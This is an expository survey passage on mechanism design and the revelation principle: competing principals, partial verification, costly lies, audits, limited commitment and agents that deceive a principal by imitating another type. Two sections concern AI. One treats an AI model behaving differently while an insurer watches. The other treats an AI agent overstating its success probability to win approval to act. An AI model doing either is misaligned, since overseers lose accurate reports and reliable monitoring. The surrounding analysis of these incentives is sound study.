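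The result shows that truthful reporting still works when principals compete, but the language is too complicated to use in finding an equilibrium. Pavan and Calzolari (2010), in *Truthful Revelation Mechanisms for Simultaneous Common Agency Games*, proposed a simpler report, in which the agent states its type and the contracts it is choosing from the other principals but leaves out the offers it turned down. In Martimort and Stole's example, each principal would ask which action the agent is getting from the other, and respond to "A" with C and to "B" with B. The agent has no reason to lie, since C gives it 10 rather than 2 when the other action is A, and B gives it 1 rather than 0 when the other action is B.

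These mechanisms reproduce every equilibrium in which nobody randomises and the agent's choice from one menu depends only on its type and the contracts it chooses from the other menus. They miss equilibria in which an indifferent agent chooses at random or lets its choice depend on offers it has rejected. Pavan and Calzolari doubt that such equilibria matter much in practice, since a shopper is unlikely to buy more from one shop because of goods they left on the shelf in another. To cover these cases too, they add further reports, such as which principal has changed its offer, and allow a report to lead to a set of contracts.

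### Several principals and several agents

When several sellers compete for several buyers, even Epstein and Peters's language is not enough. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that a principal can gain by privately telling different agents different things about its own rule. Some auctioneers do this by disclosing the reserve price, the lowest price they will accept, to only some bidders.

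In one of the paper's examples, no agent can work out a principal's decision from its own hint, but the hints together reveal it. The agents pass their hints on to a second principal, which can then match its decision to the first principal's decision and the agents' types. No mechanism without private hints can achieve this, however many messages it allows.

Private hints can also protect a principal. Takuro Yamashita showed in 2010 that with three or more agents, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if agents have no reason to lie and each principal gets more than a certain minimum. The agents enforce the outcome by jointly punishing any principal that deviates. In another of Attar and colleagues' examples, a principal tells only one agent how its rule works. This aligns that agent's interests with the principal's, so the agent refuses to join the punishment and the principal can guarantee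 itself more than Yamashita's minimum.

Attar and colleagues then proved a revelation principle that allows for these hints. Each agent truthfully reports its type and the signals it has received from the other principals. One round of signals followed by one round of reports is enough, because any outcome the parties could reach through longer exchanges is also an equilibrium outcome of this shorter exchange.

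## What if the agent can tell only some lies, or pays to lie?

The revelation principle can fail even with one principal and one agent. Its proof assumes that every type can send every message at no cost, but a bankrupt loan applicant can't produce a rich person's bank statements, and a seller who dyes old fruit has to buy the dye. Such limits help the principal because they rule out some lies and make others expensive. With these limits, the best rule may be one under which some agents lie.

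### Proof that only some types can give

*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example with three types, in which an agent can make itself look slightly better than it is. Type 1 can pass for type 2, and type 2 can pass for type 3, but type 1 cannot pass for type 3. Every type wants to be accepted, but the principal wants to accept only types 2 and 3.

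If the principal accepts anyone who claims to be 2 or 3, type 1 claims to be 2 and gets in. The principal should accept only the claim "3". Type 3 makes this claim honestly, type 2 makes it falsely, and type 1 cannot make it. A truthful rule cannot do as well, because it would have to accept an honest "2", which type 1 can also say.

The usual proof breaks down at the step where the principal replaces each message with the type that sends it. Suppose type 2 used to say "3". Under the new rule it says "2", and the principal treats this as a "3". Type 1, which could not say "3", can say "2" and get the outcome meant for type 2.

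Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, found a condition under which the revelation principle holds when an agent's possible messages depend on its true type. This nested range condition requires the possible lies to be transitive, meaning that if type a can pass for b, and b can pass for c, then a can pass for c. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, extended this work to costly lies. When lies are either free or impossible and the principal cannot use payments, the principle holds exactly when the possible lies are transitive. If they are not transitive, the principal can reach at least one goal only by letting a type lie, although a truthful rule may still be best for its actual goal.

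Some natural limits on lying are transitive. A customer in an online market may be able to claim she arrived later than she did, but not earlier. If someone who arrived at 9 o'clock can claim 10, and someone who arrived at 10 can claim 11, then the 9 o'clock arrival can claim 11 too. A limit on the size of the lie is not transitive. If borrowers can add at most 20 points to their credit scores, a borrower with 600 can pass for 620 and one with 620 can pass for 640, but one with 600 cannot pass for 640.

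Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the best rule is NP-hard when the lies are not transitive, even if there are only two outcomes and all types want the same one. When the principal accepts a claim, it accepts every type that can make that claim, including types it wants to reject. With thirty possible claims, it has more than a billion sets of claims to choose from. When the lies are transitive and all types rank the outcomes in the same order, the principal needs to consider only truthful rules, and Zhang and colleagues give a fast method for finding the best one.

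### Paying for the truth, or asking for more proof

Payments sometimes let the principal get the same result with truthful reports. Suppose acceptance is worth 20 to every type in the three-type example. The principal can accept anyone who claims to be type 2 or 3 and pay 20 to anyone who claims to be type 1. Nobody then gains by lying, but the principal could have had the same result without paying anything by accepting only the claim "3".

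Payments can't always keep every type honest. Suppose that type 3 can also pass for type 1, and that acceptance is worth 25 to type 1 and 20 to the others. To keep type 1 honest, the principal must pay it at least 25 more than type 2. Type 3 would then rather claim to be type 1, unless the principal pays type 3 at least 5 more than type 2. But type 2 can pass for type 3 and collect the extra 5, so the principal must pay type 2 that much more as well, which raises the payment type 1 needs. No set of payments keeps all three types honest, although accepting only the claim "3" still works. Kephart and Conitzer showed that, when payments can vary, the revelation principle fails only because of circles like this one, where a chain of lies leads back to the type that started it.

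The principal can also ask for the agent's type and then choose a test based on the answer, as in Ball and Kattwinkel's *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (2025). In the three-type example, an agent that says "2" would have to show that it can pass for type 3. Type 1 gains nothing by saying "2", so every type can report honestly. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that if the principal can reach an outcome by exchanging messages and giving one test, it can also reach that outcome when the agent reports its type truthfully and tries its best on the test.

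A principal can reserve a prize for people who pass a test, because people without the ability cannot pass it. The principal cannot reserve a prize for people who are unable to pass, because anyone can fail on purpose by not trying. A good pianist, for example, could play badly to win a prize meant for bad pianists.

Asking for the type first restores honest reporting, but it does not make the principal's search much easier. As Kephart (2017) points out in the thesis behind the paper with Conitzer, the hard part is still working out which proof each type should give.

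Real tests are imperfect, and an online check for student discounts will let through some people who are not students. In the supplier example, suppose the buyer inspects any supplier that claims a cost of 5 and cancels the deal if the cost turns out to be 2. If inspections catch half of the false claims, the low-cost supplier's expected gain from lying halves, so its information rent falls from 3 to 1.5 for each unit in the small order. The buyer then raises that order from 2 units to 3.5.

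| Share of false claims the inspection catches | Order from the cost-5 supplier | Rent to the cost-2 supplier | Buyer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| Half | 3.5 | 5.25 | 19.06 |
| All | 5 | 0 | 22.25 |

Ball and Kattwinkel found the same gradual change for a seller that can partly check its customers' claims. As the checks improve, the seller's best scheme moves continuously from the ordinary menu to the one it would use if it knew every customer's type.

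### When a lie has a price

Kephart's thesis gives an example in which a seller knows whether a crate of produce is fresh, decent or rotten, and the buyer sees only how it looks. The seller can use dye to make a decent crate look fresh at a cost of 10, a rotten crate look decent at a cost of 10, or a rotten crate look fresh at a cost of 30. A sale is worth 20 to the seller. The buyer wants every crate that isn't rotten.

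If the buyer accepts crates that look fresh or decent, the seller dyes rotten crates to look decent and gains 10. The buyer should instead accept only crates that look fresh. The seller then dyes decent crates to look fresh and still gains 10, but doesn't dye rotten ones because making them look fresh would cost more than the sale is worth.

The money spent on dye is wasted, so the buyer might prefer to accept crates honestly reported as decent at a discount of 10. The seller of a decent crate would be just as well off as before, and the buyer would keep the 10. The discount is only just enough to deter the seller of a rotten crate, who would spend 10 on dye and lose 10 on the price, using up the whole 20 that a sale is worth. If a sale were worth 25, the seller would gain 5 by dyeing a rotten crate, and the honest version would fail.

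Kephart proves that such a replacement always works, whatever the principal's goal, exactly when the costs of lying obey the triangle inequality. For any types a and b and any message x, this says

cost(a → x) ≤ cost(a → b) + cost(b → x).

In the produce example, lying from rotten to fresh costs 30, but the two smaller lies, from rotten to decent and from decent to fresh, cost only 20 together. Under an honest rule, the decent seller pays what its lie would have cost and tells the truth instead. A rotten seller can then claim to be decent and get the same outcome for 20 instead of 30, by paying for one small lie plus that charge.

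A principal may also be able to make lying more expensive by asking for more evidence. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) cites Deneckere and Severinov, who showed that when agents must send many signals instead of one, the principal can get close to an efficient result even if each misrepresentation costs little.

### Contracts that tolerate some falsification

Managers whose pay depends on reported profit can raise their pay by working harder or by manipulating the accounts. Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, concluded that no contract based on reported earnings can make a manager both maximise profit and report it honestly, so an efficient contract has to tolerate some manipulation.

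The reason is that small lies cost almost nothing in their model. Suppose a manager can add e to the firm's profit through effort that costs him e²/200, and can inflate the report by z at a cost of z²/50. If he receives a share s of reported profit, he chooses e = 100s and z = 25s. He reports honestly only if his share is zero, and then he does no work. With a share of 80%, he adds 80 to the profit and reports 100. After subtracting his effort cost of 32 and his manipulation cost of 8, 40 remains for him and the owner to divide, which is the most any fixed share can achieve. The owner can predict that 20 of the reported 100 is false and lower the rest of his pay to match.

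Lauzier (2021) shows in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* that manipulation is sometimes worth tolerating even when small lies are expensive, depending on how the cost grows with the size of the lie. If an entrepreneur inflates profits with secret loans at a constant interest rate, each extra dollar of false profit costs the same. The financier can then replace any contract that leads to manipulation with one that pays the entrepreneur, for each true profit, what he would have kept after manipulating and paying the interest. He earns the same in every case, so he works just as hard, and nobody wastes money on interest. This is the honest replacement from the produce example, and it works because one big lie costs no more than the small lies that add up to it.

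The replacement can fail if the cost of a lie rises faster than its size. For example, suppose a firm's profit can be poor (0), fair (10) or good (20). Reporting a result one step too high costs the manager 1, and reporting it two steps too high costs him 4. Hard work costs him 1.5, raises the chance of a good result from 30% to 80% and lowers the chance of a poor one from 60% to 10%.

To get honest reports, the owner can pay at most 1 more for a fair result than for a poor one, and at most 1 more for a good result than for a fair one. Hard work then raises the manager's expected bonus by at most 1, which is not enough. If the owner instead pays a bonus of 3 for a good report and nothing otherwise, hard work raises what the manager expects to earn by 1.5, which is just enough. The manager lies only when the result is fair, spending 1 to report it as good. When the result is poor, reporting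 it as good would cost more than the bonus. The owner pays an average bonus of 2.7, and the firm's average profit rises from 7 to 17.

The owner can't remove this lie by paying the manager 2 for an honest fair result. A manager with a poor result would then spend 1 to report a fair one, and the reward for hard work would again be too small.

Manipulation can make reports more accurate. Povel and Strobl (2019), in *Lying to Speak the Truth*, consider a manager whose hard work sometimes produces a misleadingly bad signal. When only managers who worked hard find it worthwhile to correct such signals, a good signal becomes better evidence of effort.

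Insurers face a similar problem when customers exaggerate their losses. *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* (Crocker and Tennyson, 2002) studies claims that customers can falsify so well that an audit would find nothing. The insurer does best to pay less than a dollar for each extra dollar claimed, which makes exaggeration less profitable but also underpays honest customers with large losses. The risk of litigation limits how much the insurer can underpay.

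### Audits and fines

If an audit can uncover a lie, the principal can fine the liar. Suppose the agent gains G from a lie, and the principal catches it with probability q and charges a fine κ. The agent expects G − qκ from lying, so the truth is at least as good when

κ ≥ G/q.

The smallest sufficient fine is the gain from the lie divided by the chance of detection. If several types might tell the same lie, the fine must be at least the largest of these ratios, which may not be that of the type with the most to gain. For example, a type that gains 200 and has a 30% chance of detection requires a fine of about 667, while a type that gains 50 and has a 5% chance requires a fine of 1,000.

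In the supplier example, the cheap supplier gains 15 by lying if the buyer offers to buy either 8 units for 16 or 5 units for 25. If audits catch 30% of such lies, a fine of 50 cancels the gain, and the buyer earns the full 22.25 on average.

The result is weaker if the supplier cannot pay that much. With a fine of at most 20, a liar expects to lose 6, the same as the cheap supplier's rent under the best menu. The buyer can therefore cut the price of the 8 units from 22 to 16, but it still orders only 2 units from the expensive supplier. Its average profit is 20. Audits also cost money, and a buyer that expects nobody to lie has little reason to carry them out (see "What if the principal cannot promise to ignore what it learns?").

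*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) applies the formula to a proposed insurance contract for companies whose AI agents can take costly actions, such as issuing refunds. Each company declares which AI model it runs, and the insurer charges more for less reliable models. A company could declare a reliable model and run a less reliable one.

In Chen's worked example, an agent issues $1,000 of refunds. The charge is $500 for a reliable model and $700 for an unreliable one, so falsely declaring a reliable model saves $200. To check the declaration, the insurer compares the agent's rates of malformed commands and attempted destructive actions with those expected from the declared model. If this check catches 30% of false declarations, the smallest fine that removes the gain from lying is $200/0.3, or about $667.

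No fine, however large, deters a profitable lie that the check has no chance of detecting. The insurer then has to improve the check, remove the option from the menu or accept the lie. Chen also assumes that the check never flags an honest company. If it wrongly flagged one honest company in twenty, the fine would cost companies with reliable models $33 each on average, and the insurer might have to lower its prices to keep them. The contract also depends on the company using the same model throughout, and on the unreliable model not behaving like the declared one while the insurer is watching (see "What can an agent gain when the principal infers its type from behaviour?").

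### Scores that come with a prize

If an agent can send any message and the principal cannot change the payments, the agent may have no reason to be honest. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent, such as an AI system, that asks for permission to act and reports the probability that its action will succeed. A fixed scoring rule rewards accurate reports, but the agent also values permission. The principal controls only which reports lead to approval.

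In the running example, the principal wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success. Under the scoring rule, an agent that believes the chance is p and reports r expects to lose (r − p)², and approval is worth 0.09 to it. It will therefore overstate its belief by up to 0.3 to get approval. If the principal approves every report of at least 0.4, agents with beliefs of at least 0.1 will get approval.

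The principal should approve only reports of at least 0.7. Agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 then all report 0.7, those above 0.7 tell the truth, and those below 0.4 don't lie because it would cost them too much. The principal approves exactly the actions it wants to, although many of the reports are false. The costs here break the triangle inequality, as they did with the produce. A single lie from 0.4 to 0.7 costs 0.09, but two lies of 0.15 would cost only 0.045 together.

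This works only if approval is worth at most 0.36. Above that, an agent with a belief slightly below 0.4 would gain by reporting certainty, so no bar would separate the agents perfectly.

If the principal could also charge the agent 0.09 for approval, the agent would report truthfully, because it would no longer gain anything from approval itself. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this charge would not improve the principal's decisions, which are already as good as possible. The charge would help other people who rely on the reports, because without it, anyone who takes a report of 0.7 at face value will overestimate the action's chance of success, which may be as low as 40%.

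## What if the principal cannot promise to ignore what it learns?

When a supplier picks 2 units for 10 from the best menu in the supplier example, the buyer learns that the supplier's cost is 5 and would now like to order the efficient 5 units. The buyer has to keep the order at 2, because if low-cost suppliers expected the larger order, they would pick the small contract too. In a single deal, a signed contract is enough to commit the buyer. But many buyers and suppliers trade repeatedly, so the buyer writes next year's contract knowing what the supplier chose this year.

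Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, give two reasons why a principal may be unable to commit to a long-term contract. A government cannot bind its successors, and private parties often cannot describe next year's tasks and technology well enough to put them in a contract.

### The same supplier, twice

Suppose the buyer orders in two rounds, the supplier's cost stays the same, and neither side discounts the future. A buyer that can commit to both rounds does best by repeating the one-round menu, which earns it 34 on average. In effect, it promises not to use in round two what it learned in round one.

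If the buyer can commit to only one round at a time, and each type picks its own contract in round one, the buyer knows the supplier's cost by round two. It then offers to buy 8 units for 16 from a supplier that reported a cost of 2, leaving it no profit, and 5 units for 25 from one that reported a cost of 5. A low-cost supplier that claimed the higher cost in round one would therefore earn 15 in round two. To get it to report honestly, the buyer has to add this 15 to the round-one payment for 8 units, raising it from 22 to 37.

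The buyer then earns 11 from the cheap supplier and 8 from the expensive one in round one, an average of 9.5. In round two it earns the known-cost average of 22.25, for a total of 31.75. Compared with the repeated menu, the buyer loses 2.25 and the supplier gains 4.5 on average. Together they are better off because the expensive supplier now gets the efficient order in round two.

The buyer might do better if it learned less. Suppose some cheap suppliers take the small contract in round one. The buyer is then unsure about anyone who took it, so it offers a less generous small order in round two, and hiding pays less. With the orders and payments adjusted in each case, the buyer's profit is:

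| Share of cheap suppliers that hide in round one | Small order in round one | Payment for 8 units in round one | Small order in round two | Buyer's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 37 | 5 | 31.75 |
| Half | 4 | 38.50 | 3.5 | 30.44 |
| All | 5 | (nobody takes it) | 2 | 29.50 |

The profit falls steadily as the share rises, so full separation is best here.

Economists call the agent's reluctance to reveal good news the ratchet effect, because a good result today leads to harder terms tomorrow. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied it in central planning, where firms produce less than they could to avoid demanding targets. Their planner pays a fixed amount plus a bonus per unit, and revises both after seeing the first year's output. The planner may accept a worse scheme in the first year to find out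 how productive the firm is. Freixas et al. expect the first-year bonus to be higher than it would be if there were only one year, because a productive firm then loses more by holding back output.

Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive. Regulators create the same temptation when they reset a company's targets after a good year (see "Have menus made firms and people report truthfully in practice?").

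### A large first payment can attract the wrong supplier

The payment of 37 does not tempt the expensive supplier, which would spend 40 making the 8 units. But suppose the second contract covers two years of supply instead of one. Hiding is then worth 30 to the cheap supplier, so the buyer has to pay it 16 + 6 + 30 = 52 for the 8 units in the first year. At that price the expensive supplier would also claim a cost of 2, make a profit of 12, and then turn down the second contract. Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, call this strategy "take the money and run".

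To see how far apart the two first-round orders must be, write (q, t) and (Q, T) for the cheap and expensive suppliers' first-round contracts, and let S be the number of units that the buyer will later order from a supplier it believes to be expensive. The cheap supplier can earn 3 on each of those units by hiding, and the expensive one can leave after the first round. Honest reports in the first round therefore require:

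- t − 2q ≥ T − 2Q + 3S
- T − 5Q ≥ t − 5q

Adding the two inequalities gives q − Q ≥ S. With one more round, S is 5, and the orders of 8 and 2 differ by 6, which is enough. With a two-year second contract, S is 10, so they are too close together. The buyer's best menu that keeps both types honest then offers a choice between 10 units for 50 and no order in the first year, and it earns the buyer 44.5 over the three years. The buyer would earn 46.5 by ordering 5 units for 25 from everyone in the first year and learning nothing until the second contract.

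The problem is worse with more than two types. If costs can be 2, 3.5 or 5 and there are two equal rounds, then by the same reasoning the first-round orders must differ by at least 5 units between the two most expensive types and by at least 6.5 between the two cheapest. The cheapest supplier would have to deliver at least 11.5 units, but the buyer has no use for more than 10.

Laffont and Tirole proved in 1988, for their model of a regulated firm with hidden effort, that no first-round menu can separate all the types if any cost in a range is possible. Under the menu for costs spread evenly from 2 to 5, for example, a supplier with a cost of 3 that reports 3.1 loses only 0.01 in the first round. But a buyer that believed the report would order 6.9 units at 3.1 each in the second round, giving the supplier a profit of 0.69. If the buyer pays more for admitting a low cost, suppliers with slightly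 higher costs understate them, collect the money and leave before the second round.

Many types must therefore share a contract. Laffont and Tirole showed that if each first-round cost target attracts an unbroken range of firms, and the cost of effort rises with its square, the targets must be a minimum distance apart. In the hidden-effort example, where the job costs between 40 and 60 before any effort, that distance is 20 when neither side discounts the future. Under the one-round menu, by contrast, firms finished at every cost from 20 to 60.

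When the possible firms are nearly alike, the regulator's best scheme either sets a single target for almost all of them or is a complicated one in which quite different firms still choose the same target. Under a single target, the efficient firms slack off in the first round, and the least efficient work harder than they would if the regulator knew their costs.

Partial learning also loses its value over an indefinite number of rounds if the parties are very patient. Gerardi and Maestri studied a firm and a worker whose cost is high or low, and who leaves for good if he rejects every contract. If the parties care little about the future, the firm can learn the worker's type gradually, because a low-cost worker chooses at random between two contracts until he picks the one that only a low-cost worker would choose. If they are very patient, the firm either offers both types the same contract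 for ever or offers terms that only the low-cost worker will accept, so the high-cost worker quits at once.

The firm drops the high-cost worker if the probability of a low cost exceeds the ratio of its profit from a known high-cost worker to its profit from a known low-cost one. In the supplier example the ratio is 12.5/32, or 39%, ignoring a fixed cost that the worker bears each period in Gerardi and Maestri's model. The two costs are equally likely, so the buyer would order 8 units for 16 in every round and earn 16 per round on average. Even with only two rounds the buyer would earn 32, slightly more than 31.75, but only if it could refuse to deal again with a supplier that turned it down. Otherwise the buyer would return with an offer of 5 units for 25, and the low-cost supplier would wait for that offer.

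### Where the proof breaks

In the proof of the revelation principle, the principal applies the old rule to the message that the reported type would have sent. This step assumes that the old rule fixes everything the agent gets. If the principal also chooses later terms, those terms depend on what it concludes from the message. A reported type can reveal more than the old message did, and the principal's later choices then change even if it applies the old rule exactly.

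In the two-round plan, everyone delivers 5 units for 25 in round one and chooses from the usual menu in round two, so a cheap supplier earns 15 and then 6. In the direct version, the buyer first asks for the supplier's cost and orders 5 units for 25 whatever the answer. An honest cheap supplier still earns 15 in round one, but the buyer now knows its cost and leaves it nothing in round two. If it reported a cost of 5 instead, it would earn 15 in each round. In the original plan, the cheap supplier keeps its rent of 6 because the buyer doesn't know its cost when round two begins.

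Collecting information can leave the principal worse off if it cannot commit to ignoring what it learns. With commitment, knowing more never hurts the principal, because it can always ignore the information.

### An agent that lies some of the time

The agent can keep the principal uncertain by sometimes lying. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, proved a version of the revelation principle for a principal that cannot fully commit and a single agent. The principal needs no more messages than there are types, and telling the truth is an optimal strategy for the agent. But the agent may still have to lie with positive probability.

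The case of the two-year second contract requires such lies. Suppose that in the first year the buyer offers a choice between 9.5 units for 47.50 and 4.5 units for 22.50. The expensive supplier takes the small order, and the cheap one takes it five times out of six. A buyer that sees the supplier take the small order therefore puts the probability that the supplier is cheap at 5/11. Its best second contract offers either 8 units for 23.50 a year or 2.5 units for 12.50 a year.

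The cheap supplier earns 28.50 from either choice. It earns all of this in the first year if it takes the large order, or 13.50 in the first year and 7.50 in each of the next two if it takes the small one. The buyer earns 46.67 over the three years, more than it could by separating the types completely (44.5) or by treating them alike in the first year (46.5).

The cheap supplier loses nothing by telling the truth here, but the arrangement fails if it always does. The buyer would then be certain that anyone who took the small order was expensive, and would offer 5 units for 25 in later years. The cheap supplier would always take the small order to get that offer. Because it lies often, the buyer stays unsure who is expensive and keeps its later offers low enough for telling the truth to be worthwhile.

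A buyer that has not committed to auditing will pay for audits only if some suppliers still lie.

Bester and Strausz's theorem assumes a finite number of types and covers only arrangements in which the principal could not do better without making the agent worse off. It does not generally extend to several agents. According to Evans and Reiche (2007), in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, it still holds when only one agent has private information, provided the parties can pay each other in advance. It fails when two or more have private information.

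### Designing what the principal learns

In Bester and Strausz's setting, the principal sees the agent's message. Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, let the agent send its message privately to the mechanism, which then publishes a signal along with the outcome. The principal therefore designs both what the agent gets and what the principal itself learns.

They proved that the principal needs to consider only what they call canonical mechanisms, in which the agent reports its type and the published signal is a belief, meaning a probability for each type. Such a mechanism has two parts:

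- The disclosure rule β turns the reported type θ into a belief μ, possibly at random.
- The allocation rule α turns the belief μ into an outcome and a payment, also possibly at random.

The outcome can depend on the agent's report only through the published belief, so a principal that wants to tailor the deal more closely to the agent's type has to learn more about that type. An ordinary direct mechanism is the special case in which the published belief always assigns probability one to the reported type.

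In the earlier example of the two-year second contract, the supplier could instead report its cost to a device that the buyer cannot look into. If the report is 5, the device publishes the belief "cheap with probability 5/11". If the report is 2, it publishes the same belief five times out of six and "certainly cheap" otherwise. The buyer orders 4.5 units for 22.50 after the first belief and 9.5 units for 47.50 after the second. The buyer earns the same 46.67 as before, but every supplier now reports its cost truthfully, and the uncertainty comes from the device's randomisation.

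For any equilibrium of any such game, there is an equilibrium with the same outcome in which the principal offers canonical mechanisms, the agent accepts them and reports honestly, and each published belief is correct. The principal's problem then has four kinds of constraint:

- The participation constraints hold as usual.
- The incentive constraints hold on average over the beliefs that may be published.
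- The published beliefs follow from the prior and the disclosure rule, so they average out to the prior. In the example, "certainly cheap" appears one time in twelve and 5/11 appears the other eleven times, which averages to one half.
- Whatever the principal offers later must be its best choice given the published belief.

The last constraint resembles the obedience constraint in Myerson's work on hidden effort. Doval and Skreta note that the principal must manage both the agent, who must be honest, and its own future self, whose choices no contract controls. Myerson's approach would suggest publishing a recommendation about which mechanism to offer next. But that mechanism would publish its own recommendations, and so on without end. Using beliefs instead avoids this regress.

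Within each round, the principal must still keep its promise to run the device as described, without looking at the report. If the signal went only to the principal instead of being published, the principal would have private information of its own, and Doval and Skreta leave open what could then happen. A principal that draws its own conclusions from behaviour, without announcing any rule, gives up this control over what it learns (see "What can an agent gain when the principal infers its type from behaviour?").

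### Selling one durable good

Doval and Skreta apply their result to a seller with one durable good, such as a house, who has two periods to sell it to the same buyer. Suppose that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that both sides value a gain in the second period at 90% of the same gain in the first. A seller that could commit would ask 50 in both periods and earn 25 on average. Without commitment, a seller that fails to sell at 50 concludes that the value is below 50 and cuts its price, so the buyer has a reason to wait. A seller that posts prices then does best by asking about 46.5 in the first period and 42.3 in the second. The buyer accepts the first price only if their value is above 84.6, and the seller earns 23.27 on average.

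Skreta proved in 2006 that posted prices are best when the seller can see the buyer's message, but another scheme can sometimes earn more when it can't. Suppose the seller offers the buyer a private draw in the first period, with a 50% chance of getting the good and a payment of 41 only if they get it. The buyer enters if the good is worth more than 41 to them. If no sale follows, the seller does not know whether the buyer stayed out or entered and lost. Enough of the buyers who lose have high values that the seller's best price in the second period is 50. The seller earns about 23.35, slightly more than it could with posted prices.

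If the seller could see who had entered, it would offer the good for 20.50 to anyone who had stayed out, and buyers would stay out to get that price. The secrecy of the draw also loosens the incentive constraints. A buyer with a value of 80 gains 39 by winning the draw and 27, after discounting, by buying later, whereas an agent who mixed between two visible messages, as in Bester and Strausz's theorem, would have to be indifferent between them.

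Doval and Skreta's own scheme adds a higher price at which buyers with the highest values can get the good for certain in the first period. They proved that a seller does better with a scheme of this kind than with the best posted prices when both sides are patient enough, the lowest possible value is zero, and the distribution of values meets a standard condition. The advantage may disappear over a longer horizon. In Doval and Skreta (2024), *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, the buyer has one of two possible values and the seller can keep making offers forever. In that setting, the seller can do no better with any mechanism than by posting prices.

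An earlier version of their paper, Doval and Skreta (2018), covers a buyer who makes two different purchases, as in online shopping. The buyer's first choice helps the seller set terms for the second purchase. The seller must weigh the gain from fitting the first deal to the buyer against the effect on the terms of the second, and may sell some buyers too little in the first deal and others too much.

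### Partial substitutes for commitment

A long-term contract helps even if the two sides can later agree to change it. In the supplier example, suppose the contract sets a round-two order of 2 units. Once the buyer knew that the cost was 5, both sides would want to raise the order to 5 units. The cheap supplier would foresee this, so the buyer would still have to pay it the extra 15 to be honest. But the buyer could spread the payment, paying 26.50 for 8 units in each round instead of 37 in the first and 16 in the second. This removes the reason to take the large first payment and leave, although with two equal rounds the buyer still earns 31.75.

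*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) compares short-term contracts with long-term ones that the parties can renegotiate. It finds that the best renegotiable contract leads to an outcome much like that of a durable-good seller that cannot commit. Ronald Coase conjectured that such a seller loses nearly all its monopoly profit, because buyers wait for the price to fall. For short-term rentals to a customer with one of two possible values, the paper finds that when both sides are patient, nearly every customer rents in every period. When high-value customers are common, a seller that could commit would charge more and serve only them.

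Whether a seller can avoid Coase's outcome depends on the contracts available. In *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2021) let the seller use a contract that can run for many periods and decide each period whether to keep or replace it. The seller then earns more than the low-value buyer would pay, however patient the two sides are. In *Coasian Dynamics with Set-Valued Allocative Efficiency*, Li (2025) studied goods such as data, where another copy costs nothing to supply and buyers can discard what they don't need. A patient seller's equilibrium profit can then range from what the lowest-value buyer would pay to nearly the best one-period profit, as long as that buyer still gets everything useful to them.

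Agents' own expectations can also protect them. In a variant of Gerardi and Maestri's model, a worker who rejects every offer can return in the next period. A low-cost worker who has revealed their type can turn down stingy offers, because accepting one would lead the firm to keep making them. A worker who expects to keep earning a rent has less to lose by revealing their type, and a patient firm can earn almost as much as it would with full commitment. This is one of many possible equilibria, so the firm can count on that profit only if both sides expect to play it.

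## What can an agent gain when the principal infers its type from behaviour?

A buyer that doesn't offer a menu might try to find out its supplier's unit cost with a trial order. Suppose it offers to buy one unit for 3. A supplier with a cost of 2 would gain 1 by accepting, and a supplier with a cost of 5 would lose 2. The buyer therefore takes a refusal as proof that the cost is 5, and orders 5 units for 25. A supplier with a cost of 2 that expects this refuses the trial order, giving up a gain of 1, and then earns 15 on the larger order.

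This buyer estimates the agent's type from its past responses and then does what would be best against that type. From 2009 onwards, computer scientists wrote algorithms that do the same, assuming that the agent always gives its best response at that moment. Even data from an honest agent can mislead such a principal (see "What happens when the principal's model of the agent is slightly wrong?"), but a strategic agent can choose what the principal learns. The ratchet effect also comes from an agent hiding its type, but there the principal expects this and pays for honesty, whereas here it assumes that the agent's behaviour reveals its true type.

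### A poacher who acts like another type

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* gives the example of a ranger who guards two conservation areas but can patrol only one at a time. A poacher learns how often the ranger patrols each area and then attacks one of them. The poacher is type A or type B, with equal probability, depending on black-market prices that the ranger cannot see.

| Ranger patrols | Poacher attacks | Ranger gets | Type A gets | Type B gets |
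|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

If the ranger patrols area 1 with probability x, type A expects 3 − 4x from attacking area 1 and 4x/3 − 1 from area 2, so it attacks area 1 when x is below 3/4. The ranger's best choice against type A is x = 3/4. Type A then expects 0 from either area and, by the usual convention, attacks the one the ranger prefers, which earns the ranger 1/2. Type B attacks whichever area has fewer patrols, so the best patrol against it is an even split, which earns the ranger 0.

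The ranger can tell the two types apart by patrolling area 1 for 60% of the time over a season. Type A would naturally attack area 1, which is worth 0.6 to it, while area 2 is worth −0.2. Type B would naturally attack area 2.

But type A does better by attacking area 2 in the trial season. It loses 0.8 that season, but the ranger concludes that it is type B and switches to the even patrol. Type B would respond to that patrol by attacking area 1, so type A does the same and expects ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1 in every later season, instead of the 0 it would have earned by being honest. Type B has no reason to pretend, so the ranger always seems to be facing type B, and earns 0.

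### The ranger's policy is a menu

The ranger can prevent this by announcing in advance how it will treat each type. The best policy keeps both patrols but now requires a poacher to attack area 2 to pass for type B. Under the even patrol, type B, unlike type A, is indifferent between the two areas, so the ranger can get it to attack area 2 by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time.

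| Patrol and attack | Type A gets | Type B gets | Ranger gets |
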